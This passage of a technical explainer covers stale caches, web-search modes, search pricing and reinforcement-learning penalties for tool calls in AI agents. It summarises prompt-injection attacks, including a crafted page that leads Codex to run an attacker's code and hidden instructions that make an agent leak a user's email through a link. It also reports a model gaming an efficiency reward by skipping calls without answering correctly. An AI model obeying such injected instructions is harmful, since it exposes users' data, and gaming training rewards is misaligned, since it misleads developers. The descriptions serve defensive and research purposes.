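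Leaving lifetimes off tool results is fairly safe if software doesn't cache results without one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) Python documentation describes a client with a built-in cache that is on by default and does not store results that arrive without a lifetime. Other software applies its own default lifetime. fastmcp_server's *caching.rs*, an optional caching layer for MCP servers, stores tool results for one hour unless the developer sets a different lifetime for a particular tool.

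A one-hour default expiry is too long for some tools. For example, the MCP specification describes a tool that returns the current time. It takes no arguments, so every call has the same cache key, and the cache could return the same time for an hour. An agent that used this cached time to calculate the age of its other results would underestimate it.

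## Answer caches based on similarity, and stored copies of the web

A tool-result cache saves work only when an agent repeats the same call with the same arguments. A semantic cache reuses a finished answer whenever a new question is close enough in meaning to an old one, so it saves more work but can also give an outdated answer to more questions. Search tools can also use stored copies of web pages, as OpenAI's Codex does by default for security reasons.

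### How a semantic cache works

Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant on March 3, "What interest do you pay on savings?" The assistant looks up the rate and answers 4%. The cache then passes the question to an embedding model, which turns it into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cache stores the vector with the answer.

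The next day, another customer asks, "What's your savings rate?" The cache computes a vector for this question and compares it with the stored ones, typically by cosine similarity:

sim(a, b) = (a · b)/(|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the closest stored question scores at or above a threshold the developer chose, say 0.9, the cache returns its stored answer. Otherwise the new question goes to the agent, and the cache stores the agent's answer.

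When the cache finds a match, the agent never runs, so it cannot check a clock, search or recognise that the question depends on the date.

Prompt caching, which Anthropic and Google offer, reuses the model's processing of repeated input text, but the model still writes a new answer each time.

### Why a stricter threshold does not help

Raising the threshold stops the cache from matching questions that are similar but different, such as one about adult savings accounts and one about children's, but it doesn't stop the cache from returning outdated answers. If the bank cuts its rate to 3.5% on March 20, and a customer repeats the first question word for word on April 3, the embedding model produces the same vector as before. The similarity is 1, which passes any threshold, so even a cache that rejected every paraphrase would return the old rate of 4%.

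A stricter threshold reduces the number of stale answers only by reducing reuse of all kinds.

Adding the date to each question before computing its vector wouldn't reliably solve this either. Two questions that differ only in their dates would probably still have very similar vectors, and a threshold strict enough to separate them would also reject many harmless paraphrases. The cache has to check the age of an answer separately from the similarity of the questions.

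### Reported savings

*Hierarchical Caching for Agentic Workflows* gives figures for two earlier semantic caches. GPTCache made responses two to ten times faster, depending on how similar the questions were, and GPT Semantic Cache reduced calls to the language model by up to 68.8%. These savings depend on how often users repeat each other's questions, so they may not carry over to another product. The figures also don't show how many answers were out of date, because a stale cache hit avoids a call just as a correct one does.

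A semantic cache saves a whole run of the agent, so it can be worth reusing somewhat older answers from it than from a tool-result cache. In the earlier example of a supplier's price, if the cache saves a 10-cent run instead of a 1-cent lookup, the break-even age rises from 86 minutes to 14.5 hours.

Plan caching saves work by storing the steps that solved an earlier task. It doesn't store the facts those steps found, so the tools run again for each new task. *Hierarchical Caching for Agentic Workflows* cites a system that cut costs by 46% this way, but treats the repeated tool calls as a weakness that its own cache avoids. Those repeated calls would help the bank, because a stored plan for finding the savings rate would return the new rate on April 3.

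### Age limits and error bounds

The simplest way to account for age is to give each stored answer a lifetime suited to its subject. Mansoor and colleagues measured half-lives in their 2026 work on semantic caching that show how much these lifetimes would need to vary. If a page has half-life h, the chance that it has changed after time t is 1 − 2^(−t/h). The table shows how old a stored answer can get before the chance of a change reaches 5%, both for its page and for the answer itself.

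| Subject | Half-life of a page | Age limit for page changes | Age limit for answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live scores and other fast-moving subjects | 3 hours | 13 minutes | 39 minutes |
| News and financial facts | 15 hours | 67 minutes | 3.2 hours |
| Company and policy facts | 16 days | 28 hours | 3.5 days |
| History and definitions | 22 days | 39 hours | 4.7 days |

The last column assumes that 34.3% of page changes affect the answer, the overall share that Mansoor and colleagues found. The true share surely varies by subject, so these limits are probably too long for live scores and far too short for history. The cache also has to classify each question correctly. The bank's savings rate could count as a financial fact, with a page-change limit of 67 minutes, or as a company policy, with a limit of 28 hours.

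A developer can also set a semantic cache's threshold to meet an error bound, for example that at most 2% of hits return a wrong answer. One way is to collect pairs of questions, have people judge whether the same answer would serve both, and choose a threshold that keeps the share of accepted pairs needing different answers within the bound.

Whether such a bound covers answers that have changed depends on what the judges compare. If they compare only the questions' wording, the identical questions from March 3 and April 3 count as a perfect match, and the 2% covers mismatched questions but not stale answers. In the earlier example of a stock level cached for an hour, 11.5% of hits were stale. If the two kinds of error are independent, about 13% of hits would be wrong despite the 2% bound.

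Facts may start to change faster after the developer sets the threshold, so a bound that covers change requires someone to keep comparing stored answers with current ones. The limit that Zhou and colleagues proved includes the change rate, and it shows how restrictive such a guarantee can be for rarely asked questions.

### Codex's search modes

An agent that uses a stored copy of the web still runs and searches, but the pages it finds may be old. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Config basics*, part of the Codex documentation, listed three search modes. The default, "cached", searches OpenAI's stored index. "Live" fetches the most recent data from the web, and "disabled" removes the search tool. Live search becomes the default if the user gives Codex full access, a setting that lifts the usual limits on the commands it can run.

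OpenAI uses the cached default to reduce exposure to prompt injection, which is dangerous for an agent that runs commands on a developer's computer. Vaughan's *Indexed Web Search* describes a May 2026 disclosure by the security company Cymulate showing that a crafted web page could make Codex run an attacker's code on Windows.

Searching stored copies of the web can confirm a model's outdated information. Suppose a library's maintainers rename a function on Monday, and the index still has the previous week's documentation on Tuesday. A model that learned the old name may search to check it, find it in the official documentation, and use it with more confidence than before.

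OpenAI makes no promise about how often it refreshes a given page. According to the crawler formula from earlier, if a page changes every ten days on average, an index that revisits it weekly would have an outdated copy 28% of the time, and one that revisits it monthly would have one 68% of the time.

Version 0.142 of Codex, released on June 22, 2026, added a fourth search mode called "indexed", according to Vaughan, an independent blogger who cites OpenAI's release notes and code. In this mode, search queries run live, but Codex can open only pages whose addresses OpenAI's servers have approved. Users can't add addresses to the approved list. Cached search remained the default in that version, so users have to select indexed mode themselves.

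Indexed search should let an agent learn about Monday's change from a search result, even if it can't open the announcement. But a short extract from a page may not be enough to write working code, and it can contain malicious instructions too.

OpenAI's other products have different defaults:

| Product | Default search | Other options |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with restricted access | Stored index | Indexed, live or disabled |
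| Codex with full access | Live | Stored index, indexed or disabled |
| Responses API, for developers' own software | Live | Stored content only |
| Agents API, for developers' own agents | Live | Stored content only, or disabled |
| ChatGPT in eligible workspaces | Depends on the workspace | Depends on the administrator and contract |

A developer who asks the same question through the Responses API and then in Codex may therefore get older information from Codex, even though both are OpenAI products. The API can also draw on real-time feeds for sports, weather and finance, which are among the subjects where stored pages go out of date fastest. OpenAI labels these feeds separately in the list of sources.

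### What stored pages protect against

Stored pages offer only partial protection against prompt injection. An attacker can't change the page as the agent reads it, but OpenAI may already have copied a malicious version into the index. Vaughan describes the cached content as "sanitised", whereas OpenAI says only that it reduces exposure and tells Codex users to treat search results as untrusted. In its guidance on offline search in ChatGPT, OpenAI warns that stored pages can still contain malicious instructions.

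The protection is stronger against data theft through web addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes an attack in which instructions hidden in a page tell the agent to open an address on the attacker's site, with private information such as the user's email address added to the end. The attacker then reads that information in the site's logs. An agent that reads only stored pages never contacts the site, so nothing reaches those logs.

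OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting for people at high risk of attack, such as executives and security teams. It limits web browsing to cached content to prevent live requests from leaking data, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*.

This kind of theft can sometimes be prevented without using old pages. OpenAI describes a method for ordinary use in which a separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations, records public web addresses. An agent can automatically load any address the crawler has recorded, because an address that existed independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. For any other address, the system either tells the agent to try another site or asks the user to approve the request. OpenAI chose this method over a list of trusted sites partly because a trusted site can redirect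 the agent to an attacker's site.

This rule checks a page's address, not the age of its contents, so its effect on freshness depends on how a site publishes changes. A library's release notes may stay at one address for years, and the agent can load the latest version. But a news report published an hour ago has a new address that the crawler may not have seen, as may a flight-status page whose address includes the flight number and date. Codex's indexed mode may use a similar rule to approve pages, but Vaughan's account doesn't establish that. If Codex does use such a rule, new pages would be the hardest for it to open.

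### Offline search in ChatGPT

Offline web search limits ChatGPT to OpenAI's stored pages in certain business, education, healthcare and government workspaces. OpenAI says it offers the mode for security and because it makes an organisation's queries less likely to go to an outside search provider. A hospital might accept somewhat older pages to keep its staff's questions private.

Freshness varies by site. OpenAI may update some content quickly, but it does not guarantee a refresh schedule for any particular address. Pages are more likely to be missing or stale if they are new, rarely visited, behind a login, dependent on scripts, or on sites that block crawlers. These include some of the pages people most need to be current, such as a customer's account or a live timetable.

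A missing page is easier to notice than a stale one. If a user asks for a page that isn't in the index, ChatGPT may report that it can't open it, and the user can upload the document instead. If the index has last month's version, ChatGPT can answer from it with an accurate citation, but a user who follows the link will see the current page, which may no longer support the answer.

OpenAI advises against using offline search to find the latest information or to prove that a source was current when ChatGPT answered. It recommends live search, where the organisation permits it, or a document the user supplies.

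### Whether anyone can see a copy's age

Agents using these products often can't tell when OpenAI copied a page, so they can't weigh its age against how fast the subject changes. Firecrawl reports that Codex's cached mode doesn't show the user or the model how fresh a page is. Firecrawl sells live web search, so it has a commercial interest in making stored search look bad, but OpenAI's documentation gives little reason to doubt the claim. The search settings in OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* control how much text the model receives, which sites it can search and the user's approximate location, but none sets a maximum age for a page.

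OpenAI acknowledges that results from ChatGPT's offline search may not include the time when it stored a page. A label showing that offline search is on may also be missing. The Responses API can also run on stored content alone. OpenAI's description of the API's citations lists a page's address, title and location, but not when the copy was made.

The agent needs to know when the index last confirmed a page's contents, and only the operator of the index has that information. A date printed on the page is a poor substitute, because a policy published in January may still apply in December, and a product page may have no date at all.

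Amazon's Bedrock service also offers OpenAI models with web search. According to Amazon's documentation, if a developer requests live access without the necessary permission, the model answers from stored content and includes a notice that it could not reach the live web. The notice gives the user a reason to be cautious, but it doesn't include the age of the stored pages.

Information from an old page can also outlast the session in which an agent reads it. Codex has a memory feature, off by default, that saves information from past sessions. Once a user turns it on, memories can draw on sessions that included web searches unless the user excludes them, according to OpenAI. By default, a memory stops being eligible for consolidation into the longer-term store after 30 days without use, so a fact from an outdated page can remain eligible for as long as Codex keeps using it.

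## Prices, effort settings and instructions that limit searching

Fetching live information costs more than reading a stored copy, and the agent's operator usually pays. The fee for a search is about a cent, but the text it returns can cost several times as much because the model processes it again at every later step. Operators can reduce both costs by making their agents search less.

### What a search costs

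Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation lists $10 per 1,000 searches, however many results each returns. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list has the same fee for current models. Both companies also charge for the text of the results at the model's normal input rate. Google charges $14 per 1,000 queries after the first 5,000 each month, but nothing for the text, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

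One question can lead to several charges under Google's newer per-query pricing. In Google's example, a model searches once for the winner of the 2024 European football championship and again for the score in the final, which counts as two queries. With Gemini 2.5 and older models, Google charges per prompt, so the second query adds nothing to the fee. Under the newer pricing, an app that answers 1,000 questions a day with two queries each would use up its free allowance in two and a half days.

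In Anthropic's sample response, a single search for Claude Shannon's birth date uses 6,039 input tokens. OpenAI bills a fixed 8,000 tokens per search for two older, smaller models. Anthropic counts search results as input both while the model keeps searching and in later turns of the conversation. Prompt caching makes this repeated input much cheaper. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra normally costs $8 per million input tokens, but 40 cents per million for text that OpenAI has already processed and stored.

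### One task with 0, 2 and 10 searches

Suppose a question and its instructions take 2,000 tokens, the answer takes 500, each search request takes 100, and each set of results adds 6,000. The agent searches one step at a time, and the model processes the prompt and all the results so far at each step. With n searches, the total input is

2,000(n + 1) + 6,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens.

That is 2,000 tokens with no searches, 24,000 with two and 352,000 with ten. The table shows the cost at standard prices for early December 2026, assuming Google's free allowance is used up.

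| Model | No search | 2 searches | 10 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, no prompt caching | 3.6 cents | 24 cents | $2.98 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, with prompt caching | 4.0 cents | 19 cents | 90 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, with prompt caching | 1.0 cent | 6 cents | 30 cents |
| Gemini 4 Argon, with prompt caching | 1.8 cents | 5 cents | 18 cents |

The OpenAI rows with caching assume that OpenAI charges the 30-minute storage rate for new text ($10 per million tokens for Astra) instead of the normal input rate.

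With caching, a task with ten searches costs 90 cents on Astra, 22 times as much as one with none, but only 10 cents of that is search fees. On Gemini, the ten-search task costs 18 cents, of which 14 are search fees. An Astra developer could therefore save a lot by shortening search results instead of skipping searches. Cutting each set of results from 6,000 tokens to 1,000 would lower the cost from 90 cents to about 31. Newer versions of Anthropic's search tool shorten results by having Claude write and run code that filters them before they enter its context.

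The first search on Astra adds about 7.5 cents in total, while the lookup in the earlier supplier-price example cost 1 cent. That raises the break-even age of a stored price from 86 minutes to about 11 hours. On Gemini, where a search adds about 1.6 cents, the break-even age is 2.3 hours. A three-day-old price is still well worth checking on either, because reusing it costs the user 48 cents on average.

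Searches also take time. Zhai and colleagues estimate 0.7 to 2 seconds per search, so ten in a row would take 7 to 20 seconds, not counting the model's own work. If a user's time is worth $30 an hour, a two-second wait costs 1.7 cents, less than the extra tokens cost on Astra. Some customers evidently value speed more than that, since OpenAI offers an Ultrafast mode at three times the standard token price. A few seconds hardly matter for background jobs, and OpenAI gives a 30% discount on some models to developers who can wait up to two hours.

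Users often don't see these charges. Someone with a flat monthly subscription pays nothing extra when the assistant searches, but the company running the assistant does pay extra. Skipping the search saves the company 7.5 cents, and the user bears the loss if the answer is out of date.

### Effort settings and cheaper models

An effort setting is the easiest control to change. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, from August 2025, says the setting controls both how hard the model thinks and how readily it calls tools, and recommends lowering it to reduce exploration and delay. Google Cloud advises developers who want faster responses from Gemini 3 to set its thinking level to low. A developer who chooses low effort only to shorten the reasoning may also get fewer searches, as happened with several models in Phukan and colleagues' test.

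OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes how a developer can now vary effort within a conversation, raising it for difficult work and lowering it for routine follow-ups, without losing the discount on stored text. The traveller's four o'clock question about her flight would probably count as a routine follow-up.

Developers can also send easy requests to a cheaper model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Troubleshooting Guide* suggests having a small model sort incoming requests and choose an effort setting for each. It also provides a "fast path" instruction, under which the model answers trivial general-knowledge questions immediately and without tools. A question about who runs a city or a company is short and looks like general knowledge, but the answer can change overnight. The instruction makes an exception when the user asks for verification, but users who don't know that anything has changed are unlikely to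 ask.

When a model is cheap, the search fee is large by comparison. At OpenAI's discounted Flex rates, GPT-6 Luna could answer the example question from memory for about a fiftieth of a cent. One search would make the answer nearly 50 times as expensive, almost entirely because of the 1-cent fee. A developer who chose Luna to save money could save more by limiting searches.

### Hard caps

A hard cap stops an agent from searching after a set number of attempts, even if the model tries to continue. Anthropic's search tool has an optional setting, *max_uses*, that limits searches within one turn. Anthropic says that questions about a single fact typically need one to three searches, while comparisons and research on several subjects can need ten or more. A cap of three would usually be enough for a single-fact question but could cut off broader research partway through.

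Failed searches count towards the cap, although Anthropic doesn't charge for them. With a cap of two, an agent whose first two searches fail can use only its training memory and what is already in its context. When a direct search exceeds the cap, the model receives an error instead of results, but the interface still reports the request as successful. A developer who monitors only for failed requests would miss the error.

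The order of searches matters too. An agent limited to two searches might plan a weekend trip by looking up a castle's history and the best route to it, then have no search left to check whether the castle is open. A scaffold that states how many searches remain at each step could help the agent save one for the opening hours, but only if the agent can tell which search is worth saving. Ning, Li and Kong found this very hard to predict, at least for questions with fixed answers.

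### Written instructions, from GPT-5 to GPT-6

Developers can also ask the model to search less. The GPT-5 prompting guide includes a template for developers who want tight control, which usually sets an "absolute maximum of 2 tool calls". It tells the model to favour a quick answer "even if it might not be fully correct". OpenAI calls that clause an escape hatch, which makes it easier for the model to stop gathering information while it is still uncertain. But the template also lets the model report its open questions and ask the user for more time.

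The troubleshooting guide has a softer version, which caps calls at two per request unless new information makes more necessary and tells the model to prefer answering from context when possible. That preference is sensible for a document the user has just pasted in, but with a flight status from three hours ago, it effectively tells the model to reuse the old status instead of checking again.

OpenAI's GPT-5 prompting guide describes a problem at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. Cursor used a prompt that told models to be thorough and get the full picture before replying. Older models needed the encouragement, but GPT-5 searched repeatedly on small tasks where its own knowledge was enough. Cursor softened the wording and reported that the model made better decisions about when to search. The guide gives no figures for the improvement and doesn't explain how Cursor judged that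 the model's knowledge was sufficient. That judgement is easy to get wrong in code, because an outdated function often still runs.

By 2026 the advice had become more careful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* replaces the fixed number with a "retrieval budget", a rule for when to stop. For an ordinary question, the model starts with one broad search and answers if the top results support the main points. It searches again if:

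- the results don't answer the question, or a required fact is missing
- the user wants a comparison or a complete list
- the model has to read a particular document
- an important claim would otherwise have no support.

The guide adds that using fewer steps must not take priority over correctness.

This is safer than the GPT-5 template because it starts with a search instead of the model's memory. But it doesn't include a result's age as a reason to search again, so a page from last year that clearly answers the question would satisfy the rule even if a newer page contradicts that answer. A developer could fix this by adding a condition, such as having the model look for a newer source when the fact changes often and the page is old or undated.

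*Using GPT-6* has no template for limiting searches. One of its sample prompts instead tells the model not to settle for a partial solution to save time, effort or tokens. Another asks it to run fewer unnecessary tests on small coding changes, since GPT-6 Astra tends to test more than such tasks need. OpenAI still wants to cut waste, but its newest advice is more about reducing repeated testing than limiting information gathering.

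According to Anthropic, Claude searches for recent events, current prices and statistics, and facts about people, organisations or products that may have changed. It answers directly when the request draws on established facts, mathematics or coding concepts, or asks for analysis of material already in the conversation. Developers can instruct Claude to search more or less often.

The list is a good first guide to how fast facts change, though some requests fit both halves of it. A library function's name can seem like stable coding knowledge, but a maintainer can change it. The traveller's second question is about a current status, even though the conversation already contains material for an answer. Claude also doesn't always follow the list. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 skipped searches in Phukan and colleagues' test.

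Google leaves more to the model, which decides whether a search could improve its answer. In Google's sample exchange, the model searches for the winner of the 2024 championship, and in Anthropic's it searches for Shannon's birth date. Neither fact will change. The examples are meant to show developers how the tools work, but real agents that searched this readily would run up large bills looking up facts they could have given without searching.

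### The case for relying on memory

Maksym Andriushchenko, an AI researcher, argued in July 2026 that searching for every statement is too expensive, and the prices above support him. If the 500-token answer in the earlier example contains 20 factual statements and the agent searches once for each, the cost on Astra with caching rises from 4 cents to about $1.99. The searches alone take 14 to 40 seconds if they run one after another. On Gemini, where the result text is free, the cost per answer still rises from 2 cents to 35 cents.

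Most of that money would be spent checking facts that don't need a fresh source, such as a city's river, founding date and country. Extra searches can also make answers worse. Wu, Lee and colleagues found that search did this to about a third of one model's good answers. An agent therefore has to draw most of what it writes from its training memory, and it is right to do so for a fact like a city's founding date.

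Even if checking all 20 statements costs too much, checking the two or three that may have changed could be worthwhile. Three searches on Astra bring the cost of the answer to about 27 cents. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the task. The same sentence about a medicine might be worth checking in a reply to a nurse but not in a draft of a novel. If an error would cost $5, a 7.5-cent search is worth its price when the chance that the stored fact is stale exceeds 1.5%. If an error would cost 50 cents, that chance must exceed 15%.

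An agent can also check facts for less than it would cost to run one search per statement on the most expensive model. A single page of a museum's website may confirm its opening hours, ticket price and address. The agent could also hand separate checks to GPT-6.2 Sol, at about 3 cents each, and keep only a one-line result in the main conversation. Twenty checks would then cost about 64 cents, less than a third of the earlier figure, though the saving depends on the cheaper model reading the sources correctly.

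The agent still has to choose which statements to check, and some facts that change, like the legal limit for lead in factory workers' blood, look settled.

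## Training that charges agents for tool calls

Developers can restrict searching after training with effort settings, caps and prompts. They can also train the model to search less by lowering its score during training as it makes more tool calls. This penalty can halve the number of calls with little loss of accuracy. But developers measure accuracy during training against stored answers, so a model can earn a full score by recalling a fact that has changed since the answer was stored.

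### How a search agent learns from scores

Reinforcement learning trains a search agent by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts each training question several times, five in the paper's runs. In each attempt, it can search, read the returned passages and search again before it answers. A program then scores the answer, for example 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't.

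The method converts each score r into an advantage, which compares the attempt with the others in its group:

A = (r − group mean)/(group standard deviation)

If three of five attempts are right, each right attempt has an advantage of +0.82 and each wrong one has −1.22. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it wrote in the attempts with positive advantages, including any search requests, and less likely to repeat what it wrote in the others. Training doesn't score the searches themselves, but if the attempts that searched were right more often, the model searches more in future.

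When every attempt in a group gets the same score, no attempt has an advantage and the model learns nothing from that question.

### The waste that penalties are meant to cut

When training rewards only correct answers, an extra search carries no penalty and sometimes helps. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent this way, and it learned to search unnecessarily, which researchers call over-search. By step 50 of training, it searched in almost every attempt, even when it could have answered from memory. The share of its searches that came after it had already found enough evidence rose to about half.

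*CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao et al., 2026) found similar waste in 221 records of two Qwen3.5 models working on GAIA, a set of questions that can take many steps to answer. A judge model marked the calls that the agent could have dropped or merged with a neighbouring call. It marked at least one call in 82.8% of the records, and 68.0% of all calls. A separate count of one model's calls gave 61.0%. In the worst cases, agents repeated nearly the same call until they hit the limit of 20 calls, usually without reaching a correct answer.

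The same agent can search when it doesn't need to and fail to search when it does. In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two search agents on questions that require several linked facts. The agents could have answered from memory in 20.2% and 27.7% of the steps where they searched. In the steps where they didn't search, 63% and 34% of what they wrote was wrong. Some of those errors may have come from faulty reasoning that a search would not have fixed, but the figures suggest that these agents needed to get better at deciding when to search, not just search less often.

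### When a penalty makes guessing pay

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and each tool call subtracts 0.1. A model that answers from memory is right 70% of the time, so it scores 0.70 on average. With two searches it is right 85% of the time but scores only 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65. Training therefore pushes it towards the less accurate method. In general, searching scores higher only if it raises accuracy by more than the penalty per call multiplied by the number of calls. In this example, answering from memory scores higher whenever the penalty per call is above 0.075.

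A penalty of 0.1 is high compared with real prices. If a wrong answer costs the user $5, as in the supplier example, this penalty amounts to charging 50 cents for a search. The earlier estimate for a first search on GPT-6.2 Astra was 7.5 cents, which would justify a penalty of 0.015. The two-search method would then score 0.82, the highest score by a clear margin.

Even a very small penalty can have a large effect, though, because GRPO divides by the spread of scores in the group. On questions the model always gets right, the size of the penalty hardly matters. Suppose all eight attempts at a question are right, four from memory and four after one search, and each search lowers the score by 0.01. The scores are 1 and 0.99, and the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if every attempt that searched had been wrong.

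When a group contains both right and wrong answers, a small penalty has too little effect. Most of the spread in rewards comes from the difference between right and wrong, so the difference between two calls and three almost disappears. In *Act Wisely*, Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue that no penalty size works well, since a mild penalty does little to reduce wasted calls and a heavy one suppresses searches the agent needs.

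When Tang and colleagues added a fixed penalty for searching, searches fell sharply, accuracy was lower than with the correctness-only reward, and training collapsed at around step 250.

### Rewarding thrift only in correct answers

In *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) presented an early design called OTC-PO. They first scored the model on correctness plus a bonus for making few tool calls, but it learned to get the bonus by making fewer calls without answering correctly. They therefore multiplied the two scores instead, so that a wrong answer scores zero regardless of the number of calls.

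OTC-PO compares each correct attempt with the correct attempt that used the fewest calls. If the model has ever answered the question correctly without a call, a correct answer with m calls scores

cos(mπ/(2m + 4))

in the search experiments, which allowed up to four calls. That is 1 with no calls, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.50 with four. If the best attempt so far needed one call, one call scores 1 and two score 0.87.

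On Natural Questions, a set of Google search queries, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only for correctness averaged 3.3 searches per question and got 44.9% right. With OTC-PO, it averaged 1.0 and got 44.6% right. A smaller model lost more accuracy with OTC-PO, dropping from 40.3% to 35.5% as its searches fell from 1.7 to 1.0. In mathematics, where the tool runs code, *AdaTIR* (2026) criticises OTC-PO for a 14.2% drop in accuracy. That matches the relative fall from 23.3% to 20.0% that Wang and colleagues reported on a 30-question maths competition, where the difference is one question.

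Multiplying the scores prevents the model from getting rewarded for wrong answers, but can still favour guessing from memory over searching. In the earlier example, answering after two searches would score 0.85 × 0.71 = 0.60 on average, while answering from memory would score 0.70.

HDPO, a method by Yan, Tong and colleagues, combines accuracy and efficiency at a later step. It computes one advantage for accuracy across all attempts and another for efficiency across only the correct ones. The efficiency score is 1/(calls + 1), so a correct answer scores 1 with no tool calls and 0.5 with one. The method then adds the two training signals, giving efficiency a weight of 0.15.

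In the same example, if half of a large group answers from memory and half after two searches, HDPO at this weight slightly favours searching. It would start to favour memory at a weight of about 0.23. Yan, Tong and colleagues found something similar in practice when raising the weight from 0.15 to 0.20 lowered scores on all five tests they compared.

At 0.15, their model used tools about 2% of the time, compared with 98% under standard training, and its accuracy rose, for instance from 51.0% to 54.1% on questions about scientific charts. But the tests covered images, documents and mathematics, where the answer is usually in the picture or follows from it, so they can't show whether the model would still search for something that changed last week.

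### Penalties that depend on the question

Another approach is to penalize tool calls mainly on questions the model can already answer. In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave the model 16 attempts at each question, at least two of them with tools disabled. The penalty for extra calls grows with the share of attempts that succeed. It can lower a successful attempt's score by at most 6% if the other 15 fail, and by up to 100% if all 16 succeed.

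Three small models trained with this method made 18% to 25% fewer tool calls than with ordinary GRPO and scored higher on average. On four sets of factual questions, one 7-billion-parameter model's calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08, while its average score for overlap with the reference answers rose from 46.8 to 51.6.

Tang and colleagues' method, SAAS, explicitly sorts questions by whether they need search. The model attempts each question with search disabled and with search enabled. If at least two of the attempts without search are right, the question counts as needing no search, and every search lowers the score of a correct answer. If only attempts with search succeed, the method penalises only searches beyond the smallest number that produced a correct answer. It does not penalise searches in unclear cases.

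SAAS repeats this sorting during training because the model changes. In preliminary runs, the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. SAAS also introduces no penalty until accuracy has stopped improving. Without that delay, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 40.9% instead of 45.8%.

With the full method, that model averaged 1.13 searches per question. The most accurate rival averaged 1.89 and scored 43.6%. A 7-billion-parameter version made fewer than half as many searches as its strongest rival, but was about one percentage point less accurate.

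### CARE-PO's fixed budget

Ye and colleagues object to OTC-PO's standard because it comes from the model's own attempts, so it tightens as the model makes fewer calls. CARE-PO instead sets a budget for each question before training starts. A judge model reduces a recorded successful run to its essential steps and counts them. It also lists the pieces of evidence needed from those steps.

The reward for an attempt is

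R = [c + (1 − c) × b × Cov] × [1 + 0.5 tanh(γ(1 − u))]

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, Cov is the share of the listed evidence that the agent's tool calls found, and b is a fraction below one third. The left-hand bracket gives a wrong answer some credit for evidence, but never enough to overtake a correct one. The right-hand bracket rewards economy and always lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The steepness γ depends on whether the prompt contains a tag asking for low or high effort. The cost u is

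u = (calls + repeated calls)/budget + (1 − Cov)

so an exact repeat counts double, and missing all the evidence costs as much as spending the whole budget.

Suppose the budget is four calls and γ is 1. An agent that finds all the evidence and answers correctly scores 1.23 with two calls, 1.00 with four and 0.62 with eight. An agent that answers correctly from memory also scores 1.00, because it saves four calls but finds no evidence. If its answer from memory is wrong, it scores zero. The table compares this design with the others on the running example, assuming a CARE-PO budget of two calls and searches that find all the evidence.

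| Reward | Memory, right 70% of the time | Two searches, right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Correctness minus 0.1 per call | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| OTC-PO, after a correct answer with no calls | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| CARE-PO | 0.70 | at least 0.85 |

Ye and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 on 300 tasks and tested them on 165 GAIA questions with live web search. They also trained each size with their own version of OTC-PO. The table gives the success rate and the average number of calls per question.

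| Model size (parameters) | Before training | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.5%, 8.3 calls | 28.1%, 4.1 calls | 31.9%, 5.0 calls | 31.9%, 7.6 calls |
| 9 billion | 40.2%, 8.3 calls | 40.6%, 5.0 calls | 39.8%, 3.4 calls | 43.8%, 4.4 calls |
| 27 billion | 51.3%, 10.7 calls | 52.1%, 5.6 calls | 57.4%, 5.2 calls | 54.7%, 6.1 calls |

So a model can make far fewer calls and do as well or better on long tasks. Much of the reduction came from runs that were already failing. For the 9-billion-parameter model at low effort, over half came from runs that had previously used all 20 calls, almost all of which had ended in a wrong answer. But the judge model classified 21% of the eliminated calls as necessary.

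Losing necessary calls did more harm on shorter questions. Ye and colleagues also tested the models on four sets in which most answers need only two linked facts, so there are few wasted calls to remove. The 4-billion and 27-billion models maintained their performance, but the 9-billion model did worse on all four sets at both effort levels. On one of them, 2WikiMultihopQA, its success rate fell from 75.8% to 70.4% at high effort and 63.2% at low effort. Across the four sets, the low-effort version made 23% as many calls as the untrained model.

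### Call-count collapse

The most extreme failure is call-count collapse, in which training produces an agent that stops using its tools. When Ye and colleagues trained the 27-billion-parameter model with OTC-PO, it fell to about one call per hundred attempts after step 300. The OTC-PO figures in the table come from a version of the model saved before this happened. In a longer run of 1,000 steps, the model collapsed again, and its success rate on the training questions also fell.

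GRPO makes a collapse hard to reverse. Once no attempt in a group makes a call, the model has no example to show it what a search would have achieved. CARE-PO adds the recorded successful run to each group of eight attempts as a ninth member. When most attempts fail, this run scores above the group's average, which trains the model to use tools again. With this method, the 27-billion-parameter model settled at about three calls per attempt.

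Together with the fixed-penalty run that Tang and colleagues describe, the collapse shows that a model trained to make fewer tool calls can stop searching entirely. Such an agent would in practice be working closed-book, even though its search tool still worked. The collapse does not show that OTC-PO always fails, however. The 4-billion and 9-billion models trained with it did not collapse, and Wang and colleagues, who tested models of up to 7 billion parameters, reported that it delayed the instability they saw in ordinary GRPO. Ye and colleagues were also running a competitor's method in their own setup.

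### A "tool-shy" agent and one that always searches

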